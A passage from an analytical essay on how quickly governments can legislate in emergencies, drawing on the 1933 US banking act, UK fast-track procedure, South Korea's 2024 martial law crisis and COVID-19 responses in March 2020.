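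The first banks reopened on 13 March, four days after the law passed. Greene reports that by the end of the month the public had redeposited about two-thirds of the cash it had withdrawn in the four weeks before the act. The act succeeded, but it passed 23 days after the governor of Michigan closed that state's banks, and Congress worked on it for only the last of those days.

### How the British Parliament shortens its timetable

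A fast-track procedure takes a bill through all its normal stages on a shortened timetable. Britain has no fixed period for passing a bill, but the Institute for Government's *Fast-tracked legislation / emergency legislation* gives the usual minimum intervals.

| Interval | House of Commons | House of Lords |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction to second reading, the debate on the bill's principles | Two weeks | Two weekends |
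| Second reading to committee, where members examine the details | One week to ten days | 14 days |
| Committee to report, where the House considers further changes | One week | 14 days |
| Report to third reading, the final debate | None | Three sitting days |

These waiting periods add up to about four weeks in the Commons and six in the Lords, not counting days of debate. A bill passed in one day therefore skips at least ten weeks in which members could read it, consult the people it affects and write amendments.

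The government normally controls the timetable in the Commons. It can propose a motion that sets how long the House will spend on each stage of a bill, and a majority of MPs must approve it. A government with a secure majority can usually get the motion approved within the day, and opponents cannot stop it alone.

It is harder for the government to speed a bill through the Lords, because it has no guaranteed majority there and the House manages its own business. Under Standing Order 44, a bill may not go through more than two stages in one day, so peers must agree to suspend the order before a bill can move faster. The government can save up to a month by introducing a second version of the bill in the Lords while the Commons is still working on the first. Peers debate the general principles of their version, then drop it when the Commons bill arrives and take the Commons bill straight into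 committee.

One peer can slow a bill by filibustering, which means talking for as long as possible. The others can vote that the speaker "no longer be heard" or vote to close the debate. Both votes need a majority of the peers present and take time, especially if several peers are filibustering. So a lone opponent in the Lords can delay the government by hours, whereas one objection in the US House in 1933 might have kept the banking bill from becoming law that day.

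The steel act of 12 April 2025 skipped all the usual intervals between a bill's stages. On 27 March British Steel had announced a consultation on closing its two blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, and ministers came to fear that its Chinese owner would let the furnaces run out of raw materials. A blast furnace that goes cold is very hard to restart, so the government had only days. Ministers announced the recall of Parliament on a Friday, and Parliament passed the bill the next day, 16 days after the company's announcement. Ministers wanted only a narrow power over one industry, and the Conservative opposition criticized their handling of the crisis but did not try to block the bill.

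Legislators can also use fast-track procedure against the government. In April and September 2019, MPs who opposed leaving the European Union without a deal used it to pass bills over ministers' objections. A legislature can therefore act quickly even if the executive is slow to see a problem, provided that a majority of its members see it and can get control of the timetable.

### How common one-day passage is

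In 2009, the House of Lords Constitution Committee published a list of bills that governments had fast-tracked since 1974. It has 48 bills, leaving out one stray entry from 1931. All but one of the 48 went through the Commons in a day. About 22 also went from second to third reading in the Lords in a day, though six others seem to have kept to the usual intervals there.

| Reason for the hurry | Bills |
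|---|---|
| Northern Ireland's peace process and devolved government | 9 |
| Correcting an error or uncertainty in the law | 7 |
| Changing borrowing limits or other funding | 7 |
| Responding to a court judgment | 6 |
| Terrorism | 4 |
| International agreements | 4 |
| Economic crisis | 3 |
| A deadline set by a coming event | 2 |
| Carrying out Budget or other Treasury announcements | 2 |
| Public concern | 2 |
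| Industrial action in prisons | 1 |
| Postponing local elections during an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease | 1 |

The committee's list of 48 bills gives only examples, so the real number is higher. The Institute for Government counts 15 expedited bills on Northern Ireland alone between 1995 and 2009, while the list has nine. Even so, the list gives a fair idea of what one-day passage usually involves. Twenty of the bills corrected the law, responded to a court judgment or dealt with public funding. Most of these were technical, and few people had a reason to oppose them. Bills pass in a day because enough members agree to it, and an emergency is only one possible reason for them to agree.

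Parliament can also act quickly on a problem that has existed for a long time. In 1996 the Commons took a day to pass a bill about the printing of statutory instruments, the detailed rules that ministers make under acts of Parliament. The official publisher had been charging for them unlawfully for more than 30 years, and the problem went unrecognised for decades. Once the bill came before Parliament, the decision took days.

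A bill from 1980 is more relevant to a government that can no longer run some of its own services. Prison officers were taking industrial action, so the state could not run its prisons normally. In one day, Parliament allowed temporary prisons, removed the duty to bring remand prisoners to court, and let the home secretary release some unsentenced prisoners whom the courts had wanted to hold. The act reduced the work that the prisons and their remaining staff had to do, which is often the quickest kind of fallback to legislate for.

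Agreement is harder to get on contested measures. Before a general election, governments try to pass their unfinished bills quickly with the opposition's help, often by removing the disputed parts. Even a popular bill can fail if there isn't enough time to settle the details. In 2024 eight bills became law through this process within two sitting days, but ministers dropped ten others, including a tobacco and vaping bill with cross-party support.

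### Which mechanisms depend on foresight

Prepared drafts work best when officials have foreseen roughly the right emergency. The British regulations of 1939 were written for a major war, which then came. Awalt's drafts are a partial exception, because they dealt with the problems of individual banks but proved useful when the whole banking system had shut down. A draft about a practical problem, such as who may take over a failing institution, may be easier to reuse than one written for a particular cause of crisis.

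Standing powers vary in scope. Ministers cannot use a power over electricity supply to reopen a bank, and proposed powers to shut down AI systems would be similarly narrow. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act is much broader because it mostly defines an emergency by its effects. These include disruption to communications or to supplies of money, food, water or energy, if the disruption threatens serious damage to human welfare. A failure of the government's own AI could therefore count as an emergency. Ministers would still have to be satisfied that the threat was real, and their regulations would lapse after seven days unless Parliament approved them. For COVID-19, the British government passed a new law, the Coronavirus Act, instead of relying on this power.

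Fast-track procedure can work even in an emergency that nobody imagined, but it needs a legislature that can meet, a majority that agrees and someone who knows what the bill should say. On 29 September 2008, the House of Representatives had a text and a deadline, but a majority voted no. A legislature can also pass the wrong remedy quickly and may then need another law to correct it.

The third premise of the fast-response argument, that legal powers and procedures would be available, therefore looks fairly strong for a country like Britain, which has a broad standing power and a legislature that can pass almost anything in a day. The premise is weaker where the constitution is an obstacle, as in Ireland, or where leaders doubt that an old law covers a new case, as Hoover did.

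If a government's AI is compromised, the greater weakness is the text of the bill. Members who vote on a bill they have not had time to read depend on whoever wrote it and on the information used to write it. In 1933 the president's staff could question the people who drafted the bill, and part of the text had been kept in Awalt's safe. A government that drafts its laws with AI could protect itself similarly by having people write and check emergency bills in advance and by keeping the finished versions on paper.

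## What governments give up for speed

Most members of Congress voted for the 1933 banking act on trust. The American law professors Posner and Vermeule think legislators in a crisis rarely have another option.

### Why legislatures hand power to the executive

Posner and Vermeule build on Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who wrote about emergencies in the 1920s and later joined the Nazi Party. Schmitt thought that legislatures and courts always come too late. Before a crisis, legislators have little reason to prepare for a threat that may never arrive, because no group of voters is demanding it. Once the crisis begins they have a reason to act, but hundreds of members in two chambers cannot handle secret or technical information and adjust policy from day to day. The executive can, and it acts first under whatever old laws it can find, then asks for new powers. The legislature grants most of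 them, because the public wants something done and the executive's proposal is usually the only one ready. On this view, politics limits the executive more than law does, so a president who has lost the public's trust can do less, whatever the statutes allow.

Their opponents follow James Madison, a main drafter of the US Constitution. They hold that the executive should act alone only until the legislature can meet and debate, and that a second chamber should restrain any panic in the first.

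After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the White House asked for authority to use force against terrorism in general. Within a week, Congress passed a version limited to those connected with the attacks. The Patriot Act, which widened powers of search and surveillance, did not become law until 26 October. House Republicans worried about civil liberties cut back some of the powers and set an expiry date. In 2008, Congress attached oversight to the bank rescue and released the money in stages, but it also let the Treasury buy a wider range of assets than the Treasury had requested. The Senate did little to slow the bill. It added tax breaks, including one for makers of wooden arrows, and voted early to put pressure on the House. Both times, the executive got the core of what it asked for and far more power than it had before.

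After the 2001 attacks, the Bush administration stretched or defied laws on surveillance and torture and claimed that the Constitution allowed it to. It made no constitutional claims during the 2008 financial crisis. Posner and Vermeule doubt that law or fear explains the difference, because officials stretched statutes and people were frightened in both crises. They point instead to the administration's credibility. President Bush's approval rating rose above 80 percent after the attacks but was in the 30s just before the financial crisis. People also directed their anger at foreigners in 2001, whereas in 2008 they blamed bankers and the government that was supposed to regulate them.

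Posner and Vermeule say their theory would have been wrong if Congress had refused the bank rescue altogether, or had responded to the attacks by restricting the president's powers in future emergencies. Neither happened, although for four days in 2008 it looked as if Congress might refuse the rescue. But the comparison covers only two crises in one country under one president, and it can't separate the effect of Bush's unpopularity from everything else that had changed in seven years.

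### Whether law still constrains

Mortenson (2014), in *Law Matters, Even to the Executive*, reviews a later book in which Posner and Vermeule extend the argument to ordinary times. Mortenson accepts that a president can break the law in secret, but points out that any driver can do the same at a stop sign. Legal rules are open to interpretation, but they still exclude some readings. Mortenson also cites case studies by the law professor Jack Goldsmith as evidence that presidents regularly obey legal limits that get in the way of their own policies. Mortenson argues that law works because people in government care about it, so scholars who keep insisting that it doesn't matter may help make that true.

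The Treasury's behavior in 2008 gives Mortenson some support. Officials had a rescue plan by April but waited until September because they believed they needed an act of Congress. Posner and Vermeule suggest that the administration, acting through the Federal Reserve, could probably have bought the mortgage assets without one. If they are right, officials waited for months because they did not read the law more aggressively. But once a broad law exists, it may restrain very little. After Congress declined in December 2008 to pass a separate rescue for the car industry, the Treasury lent to General Motors and Chrysler from the bank rescue money, reasoning that a carmaker that offers loans counts as a financial institution.

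Wallach (2015), in *Hard Financial Crisis Choices*, separates legality from legitimacy, which is roughly whether the public accepts what the government has done. In 2008 the guarantee for money market funds was legally weak but cost taxpayers nothing and caused little protest, while the bank rescue was bitterly unpopular even though Congress had explicitly approved it. *Crisis Lawyering*, Zaring's review of Wallach's book on the crisis, lists the book's ingredients of legitimacy as legality, a vote of the legislature, trust and accountability. Wallach thinks accountability can partly replace trust, because people will tolerate hasty action more readily if they expect someone to examine it afterwards. Zaring objects that it is hard to know how to apply the list to the next crisis.

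The two camps agree more than they seem to. Posner and Vermeule themselves explain 2008 by arguing that a distrusted government had to bargain harder, which took time. A government that uses up its credibility on one emergency may take longer to make its next decision.

### What a shortened timetable removes

The British government published its steel bill in April 2025 less than two hours before Parliament began debating it. The bill was five pages long, so members had time to read it but not to consult lawyers or steelmakers. The Constitution Society points out that ministers can issue directions under the act without Parliament's approval, even though disobeying a direction is a crime.

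In 2009 the chief clerk of the House of Commons told the House of Lords Constitution Committee that in extreme cases outside groups have no practical chance to comment on fast-tracked bills. Parliament's own specialist committees also struggle to report in time. A few weeks can make a large difference, however. In 2008 the government rushed through a law on anonymous witnesses after a court ruling threatened a number of convictions. The law passed about six weeks after the ruling. In that time the Law Society, which represents solicitors, commented on the draft, and it thought that it had influenced the result.

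Independent estimates take longer still. Congress passed the law to rescue Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac before outsiders had finished checking the companies' books. On 24 September, a group of economists asked Congress not to rush the larger bank rescue. Posner and Vermeule reply that delay also does harm, and that within weeks people were criticizing the administration for moving too slowly.

Haste also lets the people who write a bill add measures they already wanted. Sir John Chilcot, a retired senior civil servant, told the Lords committee that officials find it almost irresistible to add "one or two things from the back pocket" to an urgent bill. After a bomb killed 29 people at Omagh in Northern Ireland in August 1998, Parliament passed a terrorism law in two days. Ministers used it to enact a long-held plan to criminalize conspiracy in Britain to commit offences abroad. The law's main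 provision was meant to help convict members of banned groups on the word of a senior police officer. By 2009, the chief prosecutors for England and Wales and for Northern Ireland knew of no case that had relied on that provision.

The standard British example of a bad law made quickly is the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991. After several savage attacks that year, the home secretary, Kenneth Baker, brought in a bill to get rid of pit bull terriers bred for fighting and keep out three other breeds. Courts would have to order the destruction of banned dogs. The Commons took all the stages in one sitting, with the detailed examination scheduled to run until 3 am and the final vote set for 4 am. Ministers said this was equivalent to two full days. Critics told the committee that poor drafting led to a long series of court cases, many about whether a particular dog was of the pit bull type.

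Baker, by then in the Lords, defended both the act and how quickly Parliament passed it. The Home Office had consulted on dog control the year before the act, and Baker asked what people would have said if another child had died while Parliament was on holiday. He blamed the court cases on later amendments that removed mandatory destruction and gave owners a reason to keep arguing.

The act is weaker evidence against haste than its reputation suggests, because only the Commons rushed it, and the Lords still passed the bill after considering it at the normal pace. Breed is also hard to define in law, however long a legislature spends on it. The Law Society told the committee that rushed legislation is always bad, but its witness could not name another fast-tracked act that had proved unworkable. Rushed laws probably do contain more mistakes, though nobody seems to have measured how many more.

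### Safeguards for fast-tracked laws

The Lords committee proposed that ministers explain each use of fast-track procedure, rather than trying to define when a government may use it. When a bill arrived in the Lords, a minister would make a statement answering eight questions, including why each part of the bill is urgent, whether existing law would do, and what chance outsiders have had to comment. The committee also wanted a presumption in favor of a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless Parliament renews it, and a review of how the law was working within a year, or two at most. If peers found the answers poor, they could vote against suspending the rule that normally keeps a bill's stages on separate days.

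Governments adopted the easiest of these remedies first. In January 2010, ministers justified the first bill they had fast-tracked since the report, which dealt with video recordings, according to UK Parliament's *Lords Committee welcomes adoption of recommendations* (2010). By 2019 they had done so for most recent fast-tracked bills, according to the committee, as Irish Legal News' *NI* reports. Sunset clauses have been harder to secure. The Coronavirus Act 2020 had one, but the steel act does not, although Lord Hunt of Wirral quoted the 2009 report in proposing that the bill expire after a year (Parallel Parliament's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Bill Debate* (2025)). Baroness Laing, a member of the committee, complained that ministers had not answered all of its questions. The government promised to update Parliament every four sitting weeks and to hold a fuller debate before October.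 Peers did not press the safeguards to a vote, and the bill passed without amendment. The following month, the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Legislative standards of the Constitution Committee* (2025) repeated that ministers should include sunset clauses in fast-tracked bills or explain why not, and added that permanent changes should not be fast-tracked at all.

Even a sunset clause may do little to limit an emergency law. Britain's Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974, after bombings in Guildford and Birmingham. The act was due to lapse after six months, but Parliament kept renewing it, and many of its powers moved into permanent law in 2000. An expiry date can also cause another rush. In 2005, with a detention power from an earlier emergency law about to run out, Parliament passed a replacement in 17 days, ending with a sitting of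 about 36 hours. In the United States, the 2008 law that let the Treasury support Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac set a deadline of the end of 2009. Wallach recounts that the Treasury read this as a deadline for stating the maximum amount of support, and then made effectively unlimited commitments. A time limit works only if somebody is willing and able to enforce it. Courts may be willing but have little power over a determined executive, and Congress, which controls the money, usually sees no political gain in trying.

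### South Korea, 3–4 December 2024

South Korea's president declared martial law on a false basis in 2024, and its legislature overturned the decree in the same night.

At about 10:27 pm on Tuesday 3 December, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law live on television. He said the country had to be protected from pro-North Korean forces and accused the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of paralyzing the government. The constitution required the cabinet to discuss the decision first, and Yoon had met ministers for about five minutes. An order from the martial law command, effective from 11 pm, banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and placed the media under military control.

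The constitution also obliges the president to lift martial law if a majority of all the Assembly's members demand it. With 300 members, that meant 151 had to get into the building. Police had begun to close the gates before 11 pm, then let members through for about half an hour before shutting the gates again. The Speaker, Woo Won-shik, who was 67, and the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, both climbed over the fence. Lee broadcast his climb from a phone and asked the public to come to the Assembly, and thousands came.

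Helicopters carrying special forces landed in the Assembly grounds shortly before midnight. The officers who controlled the airspace over central Seoul had refused them entry for about 40 minutes because nobody would explain the purpose of the flight. At around 12:30 am soldiers broke windows to enter the main building. Assembly staff blocked the corridors with furniture and sprayed fire extinguishers at the soldiers. Kwak Jong-keun, the special forces commander, later testified that President Yoon had phoned and ordered him to drag the members out, and that he did not pass the order on. Yoon denies giving the order.

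Woo opened the session at about 12:48 am and waited for staff to formally register the motion while impatient members shouted. At about 1 am all 190 members present voted to end martial law, 18 of them from the president's own party. The soldiers began to leave. Yoon agreed to lift martial law at about 4:30 am, six hours after declaring it. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December, and on 4 April 2025 the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office. The court found no emergency of the kind the constitution requires for martial law.

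The Assembly reversed the decree in only two and a half hours, mainly because its members could act without relying on anything the president controlled. They could reach the chamber on foot and over a fence. The mobile networks stayed up, so members could call each other, and television and online video showed everyone, including the soldiers' families, what the soldiers were doing. The vote itself went through an electronic system, but the Assembly's rules let members vote by standing up if the machines fail. Timing and luck mattered too. If the helicopters had landed 40 minutes earlier, or the networks had gone down at 10:30 pm, there might not have been 151 members in the room.

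The episode counts against the strongest version of Posner and Vermeule's thesis. A legislature acted faster than the executive could, relying on a clause of the constitution that soldiers and police officers also took seriously. But politics also mattered, because Yoon was unpopular and the opposition already had a majority. A popular president with a loyal Assembly might have kept the decree in force.

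### Emergencies and democratic decline

Few emergency declarations are attempts to seize power, but they seem to make democratic decline more likely. In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney followed 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 percent more likely to erode during a state of emergency than outside one. If 4 in 100 democracies would otherwise decline in a given year, a 75 percent increase would raise that to 7.

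The study does not prove that emergency powers cause the decline. Wars and economic collapses lead governments to declare emergencies and may also damage democracy directly. Alternatively, a leader who already plans to weaken the courts may declare an emergency to do so. If the second explanation is the main one, removing emergency powers might only lead such leaders to look for another method.

During the pandemic, governments that committed more violations of democratic standards did not report fewer deaths. *Pandemic Backsliding* (Edgell et al., 2021) recorded such violations in the emergency measures of 144 countries in 2020, including discriminatory rules, restrictions on the media and limits on the legislature. Death counts from repressive governments are unreliable, but any deaths they hid would make their true results worse than reported.

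### The first briefing and the first draft

When a government acts in a day, its decision depends almost entirely on what its leaders believe at the time and on the text they are given. Yoon sent soldiers to the offices of the National Election Commission as well as to the Assembly, and later defended this by citing suspicions of election fraud that the Constitutional Court found baseless. Better information might not have changed his mind, but the cabinet meeting lasted only five minutes, so nobody had a chance to try.

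A longer timetable can give more outside groups time to check a draft for harmful clauses. Suppose each group that studies the draft has a 30 percent chance of spotting a particular harmful clause. With ten groups, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.7 to the power of 10, or about 3 percent. If there is time for only two, it is 49 percent. These numbers are invented, and the calculation holds only if the groups work independently. If they all rely on the same briefing, perhaps one that an AI system wrote, ten groups may be little more likely to spot the clause than one.

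Independent checking also adds less delay than it seems to. In the earlier example of a 75-day response, three more days of checking would make the response 4 percent longer. A government can usually accept that when the harm has been building for months. It may not be able to when a blast furnace is about to go cold, and then the checking has to happen beforehand or the law has to be easy to reverse.

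## Recognising a crisis that builds up: COVID-19 in early 2020

The governments of Britain, Canada and the United States took about three months from the first known case to accept that COVID-19 called for drastic action. Each country then passed major emergency laws within two weeks, in March 2020. Ministers can tell when a blast furnace is about to go cold, but the number of known cases in an epidemic may look manageable until a few weeks before the hospitals fill.

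### The warnings

Genetic evidence suggests that the virus that causes COVID-19 emerged between mid-October and mid-December 2019. A lawyer told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), the public inquiry into Britain's response, that the first reported case dates from 12 December, though it became known only later.

On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues about patients with an illness resembling SARS, which had killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003. Police reprimanded him for spreading rumors. The city's health commission acknowledged a cluster of pneumonia cases on 31 December, and scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January. On 20 January a Chinese government expert confirmed that the virus spread between people. Three days later the authorities sealed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million.

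The World Health Organization (WHO) declared a "public health emergency of international concern" on 30 January, a week after its expert committee had split on the question. This was the highest level of alert in international health law at the time, but it only allowed the WHO to make recommendations, which governments were free to ignore. Roughly 7,800 cases had been confirmed by then, fewer than 100 of them outside China. On 11 March the WHO began to call the outbreak a pandemic. This had no legal effect, but many governments acted in the following days.

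In between, governments took measures that suited a disease still mostly abroad. Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) held a precautionary meeting on 22 January, according to the public inquiry's second report, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025). On 31 January the US president barred entry to most foreigners who had recently been in China. On 10 February the British health secretary made regulations for England that let officials detain people who might be infected.

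Officials had few tests, so they could not easily check whether this was still true. The US public health agency, the CDC, began sending test kits to state laboratories in early February, and within days many of the laboratories found that one component did not work. Everyone involved knew about the fault, but other laboratories needed authorization to use their own tests, and regulators did not widely allow this until 29 February.

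### The laws of March 2020

On Friday 13 March, Canada's House of Commons agreed to suspend its sittings until 20 April. Before members left, both houses passed a bill that let the government spend money on urgent needs without a vote while Parliament was away, a power it normally has only when Parliament is dissolved for an election. The bill became law that day, and the new power lapsed in June.

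Eleven days later ministers sought further powers, in a draft relief bill that would have let them tax and spend without Parliament's approval until the end of 2021. The opposition refused, the parties negotiated through 24 March, and the Commons passed a version without the tax power at about 6 am the next day. The Senate approved it and it became law within hours. The opposition had enough time to find the most objectionable clause, partly because the draft had leaked on the evening of 23 March.

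Britain's Coronavirus Act became law six days after ministers introduced the bill on 19 March. The Commons passed it on 23 March, and the Lords passed it on 25 March, the day it received royal assent. Officials could produce a bill of more than 300 pages that quickly because they already had a draft for an influenza pandemic. Among other things, the act let retired health workers return to their jobs, allowed more court hearings by video and postponed local elections.

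The act did not impose the lockdown. In a televised address on 23 March, the prime minister, Boris Johnson, told people to stay at home. The BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* reports that 27 million watched. The instruction had no legal force in England until 1 pm on 26 March, when the health secretary signed regulations under a public health act of 1984. In *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, Hallett accepts that relying on public health law instead of the Civil Contingencies Act enabled rapid action, but finds that it also reduced parliamentary scrutiny, confused the public and fragmented decisions, because Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland each control their own public health law.

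In the United States, the Senate's Republican leader introduced the CARES Act on 19 March. Democrats blocked it in procedural votes on 22 and 23 March because they wanted more money for hospitals and closer oversight of loans to large companies. The Senate passed a revised bill 96 to 0 late on 25 March. House leaders planned to approve it by voice vote so that most members could stay at home. Thomas Massie, a Republican from Kentucky, demanded a recorded vote, so leaders had to bring enough members back to Washington to form a quorum. Too few of those present supported his demand, and the House passed the bill by voice vote on 27 March, as it had passed the banking act in 1933. The president signed it that afternoon. The act was worth about $2.2 trillion, three times the bank rescue of 2008, and the money took longer to pay out than the bill had taken to pass.

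### Recognition and decision times

Recognition time depends on what a government has to recognise. In the table, it runs from 12 December 2019 until each government accepted that it would have to disrupt ordinary life at home.

| Country | End of recognition | Recognition time | Binding decision | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 13 March: Parliament suspends its sittings | 92 days | 25 March: relief act | 12 days |
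| United States | 13 March: president declares a national emergency | 92 days | 27 March: CARES Act | 14 days |
| Britain | 16 March: prime minister asks people to avoid contact with others | 95 days | 26 March: lockdown regulations for England | 10 days |

These periods could reasonably be measured differently. If the virus emerged in mid-October, recognition took about two months longer in each country. If the clock starts with the WHO's declaration on 30 January, recognition took 43 days in Canada and the United States and 46 in Britain. If British recognition ended only on 23 March, when ministers accepted that the lockdown had to be compulsory, recognition took 102 days and the decision took three. If Canada's spending law of 13 March counts as its binding decision, that decision took less than a day. In each case, recognition still makes up at least three-quarters of the time to a binding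 decision.

Congress took almost exactly as long to decide in 2020 as in 2008, when it needed 15 days to decide on the bank rescue. Recognition was much faster than in the financial crisis, when it took 406 days, but an epidemic leaves much less time to act.

### Why a delay of days matters

If N₀ people have an infection and the number doubles every d days, then after t days the number is

N = N₀ × 2^(t/d).

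Suppose 1,000 people are infected and the number doubles every three days. There will be about 5,000 infections after a week, 25,000 after two weeks and just over a million after 30 days. If hospitals could cope with at most a million infections, the government would have 30 days to bring the epidemic under control. Doubling the number of hospital beds would give it only three more days.

Deaths are a late signal of an epidemic's size. England recorded its first COVID-19 death on 5 March. Imperial College London researchers estimated that about 1 percent of the people infected in England at the start of the epidemic died. Death typically comes around three weeks after infection, so a first death suggests about 100 infections three weeks earlier. If infections double every three days, those 100 become 12,800 by the day of the death. At that rate, a minister who waits for deaths to mount before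 accepting harsh measures is judging the epidemic by its size three weeks earlier, when it was less than a hundredth as large.

Counts of confirmed cases were also a poor guide to the epidemic's size while tests were scarce. Britain had about 100,000 new infections a day when its lockdown began, according to *100,000 infections every day* (2020), an article by the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine about its modelling. Official tests had found only 6,650 cases in total by then.

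### What the UK inquiry found about February 2020

Hallett's report on political decisions, published on 20 November 2025, sums up the response of the governments in London, Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast as "too little, too late". Hallett calls February 2020 "a lost month". According to The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report*, the cabinet did not meet during the school half-term break that month, and Johnson did not chair any meetings of Cobra, the government's emergency committee.

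Ministers in all four governments knew that in the reasonable worst case the virus would infect up to 80 percent of the population. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* lists several reasons why they failed to act on this. Too little testing hid how far the virus had spread, the health department gave misleading assurances, and many people believed that the country was well prepared. It was clear only by 13 March that there were several times as many cases as officials had thought and that merely slowing the spread might not stop hospitals from being overwhelmed.

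The assurances misled the center of government without anyone tampering with a system. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, told the prime minister's office and the Cabinet Office that the health department was managing the crisis effectively. Hallett found that this assurance was unjustified and that the department's most senior official did not correct it. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the inquiry that Hancock "had a habit of saying things which he didn't have a basis for". Hancock denied misleading colleagues and said that nobody had raised these concerns at the time. Colleagues began to doubt the assurances in April, after the lockdown had started, when they could compare what the department had promised with what it had delivered. The head of the civil service then began to double-check what Hancock said about the department's programs.

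The governments had also made no plans for imposing or ending a lockdown. Hallett rejects the criticism that the lockdown was wrong. She argues that ministers had no acceptable alternative by late March, but blames them for reaching that point. She thinks the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary if the voluntary restrictions of 16 March had come sooner. In the Cabinet Office's *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report* (2026), ministers broadly accept the recommendations and describe new operational plans for each catastrophic risk. These plans should speed up decisions, but they will help governments recognise a crisis sooner only if someone is willing to say early on that one of those risks has arrived.

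### The estimate of 23,000 avoidable deaths

The inquiry's best-known finding is that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave, up to 1 July 2020, by 48 percent, or about 23,000. The figure comes from Imperial College's *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021).

Their model divides the population of each of seven English regions by age and tracks people as they go from susceptible to exposed to infectious, and then recover, enter hospital or die. It treats care homes separately. The researchers adjusted the model until it reproduced the recorded deaths, hospital admissions, test results and blood surveys, then used it to estimate the reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when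 it is below 1. They estimated that R was 2.8 at the start and 0.68 in the middle of the first lockdown, and concluded that only the national lockdowns had kept it consistently below 1. When they reran the model with earlier measures, deaths fell from 48,600 to 25,600, with a 95 percent range of 15,900 to 38,400, so acting earlier could have saved between about 10,000 and 33,000 lives.

In a February 2026 letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, the Office for Statistics Regulation objected to how the inquiry had presented the 23,000 estimate. The inquiry's executive summary had said that modelling "has established" the reduction, which overstated the certainty. Neil Ferguson, a senior member of the Imperial team, also confirmed to the regulator that the researchers had modelled both the voluntary measures of 16 March and the compulsory lockdown of 23 March as starting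 a week earlier. The 23,000 is therefore an estimate for starting the whole sequence on 9 March, but the inquiry had described it as the effect of imposing the lockdown on 16 March. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the inquiry's secretary conceded that "established" was too definitive but stood by the broader finding that an earlier lockdown would have saved many thousands of lives.

The statistician Simon Wood raises a deeper objection. The Imperial model lets the transmission rate change direction only at certain dates, mostly those of government policies, which may make the policies appear to have caused changes that began earlier. Wood and Ernst Wit refitted the model with a smooth curve in place of the fixed dates and corrected some of its assumptions about how long the illness takes to develop. In their version, R had probably fallen below 1 before the full lockdown began, and they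 think the model is not a sound basis for estimating deaths under a different timetable. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024), which the Royal Statistical Society debated in April 2025, examines the same question for several other European countries.

If Wood is right, the compulsory lockdown mattered less than the inquiry thought, but timing may have mattered just as much. The epidemic turned around in mid-March, presumably because of the voluntary measures and people's own caution, and the same change in behaviour a week earlier would have come when fewer people were infected. But people might not have been as cautious a week earlier, when there was less to frighten them.

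Other estimates differ widely. An earlier version of the Imperial study, which the Science Media Centre quotes, had deaths falling from 36,700 to 15,700. A simpler model in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* cuts confirmed cases by 74 percent and deaths by 34,000. If steady growth over one week explains the whole of that 74 percent, cases were doubling about every 3.6 days. The 47 percent fall in the published Imperial figures would correspond to doubling every seven and a half days. (The Imperial model is not that simple, and in it infections in care homes went on rising after the lockdown began.)

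Some critics doubt that lockdowns did much. One, in an opinion piece for UnHerd (2025), cites a review that found an average reduction in COVID-19 deaths of just over 3 percent, and a study that found no lower excess deaths in countries that acted earlier. Comparisons between countries are a weak test of timing, because the same date can fall early in one country's epidemic and late in another's. Even within England, Knock and colleagues estimate that the epidemic began about two weeks earlier in London and the South East than elsewhere. The figure of 23,000 is best read as one model's estimate, with a wide margin of error. The claim that a week's delay was harmful is better supported, since nobody disputes that infections were multiplying quickly in early March.

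### Whether governments copied one another

The Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker, which the University of Oxford's school of government started in March 2020, gave researchers a common measure for comparing policies across countries. Volunteers read official announcements and news reports and scored each government's policies every day. School closures, for example, score 0 for no measures, 1 for a recommendation, 2 for closing some types of school and 3 for closing all of them. A policy that covers only part of the country loses half a point. Each score is then divided by the maximum and multiplied by 100, so closing every school nationwide scores 100, and closing every school in only one region scores 100 × (3 − 0.5) / 3, or about 83. The tracker's stringency index is the average of nine such scores, eight for restrictions and one for public information campaigns. It measures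 how strict the rules were, not whether people followed them or whether they were wise.

*Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) used such data to study why governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, acted when they did. These countries had very different epidemics, populations and hospitals, but most of them adopted similar restrictions within a short time in March 2020. The researchers concluded that governments had based their decisions on what other countries were doing. Stronger democracies were slower to react, and other countries' choices influenced them more.

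It is hard to tell how much governments were copying each other, because they had other reasons to act in the same weeks. The virus was reaching neighboring countries at about the same time, and all of them heard the WHO call it a pandemic on 11 March. Italy locked down nationally on 10 March, and governments that followed may have been responding to evidence rather than just copying, because Italy's overcrowded hospitals showed them what the disease would do to their own.

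Either way, governments seem to have acted partly because foreign governments had. Such influence can speed up decisions, as it did in the bank rescues of 2008. But if most governments wait for others to move, they will all act late, and how fast they respond will depend on the few that judge the danger for themselves.

### Places that acted early

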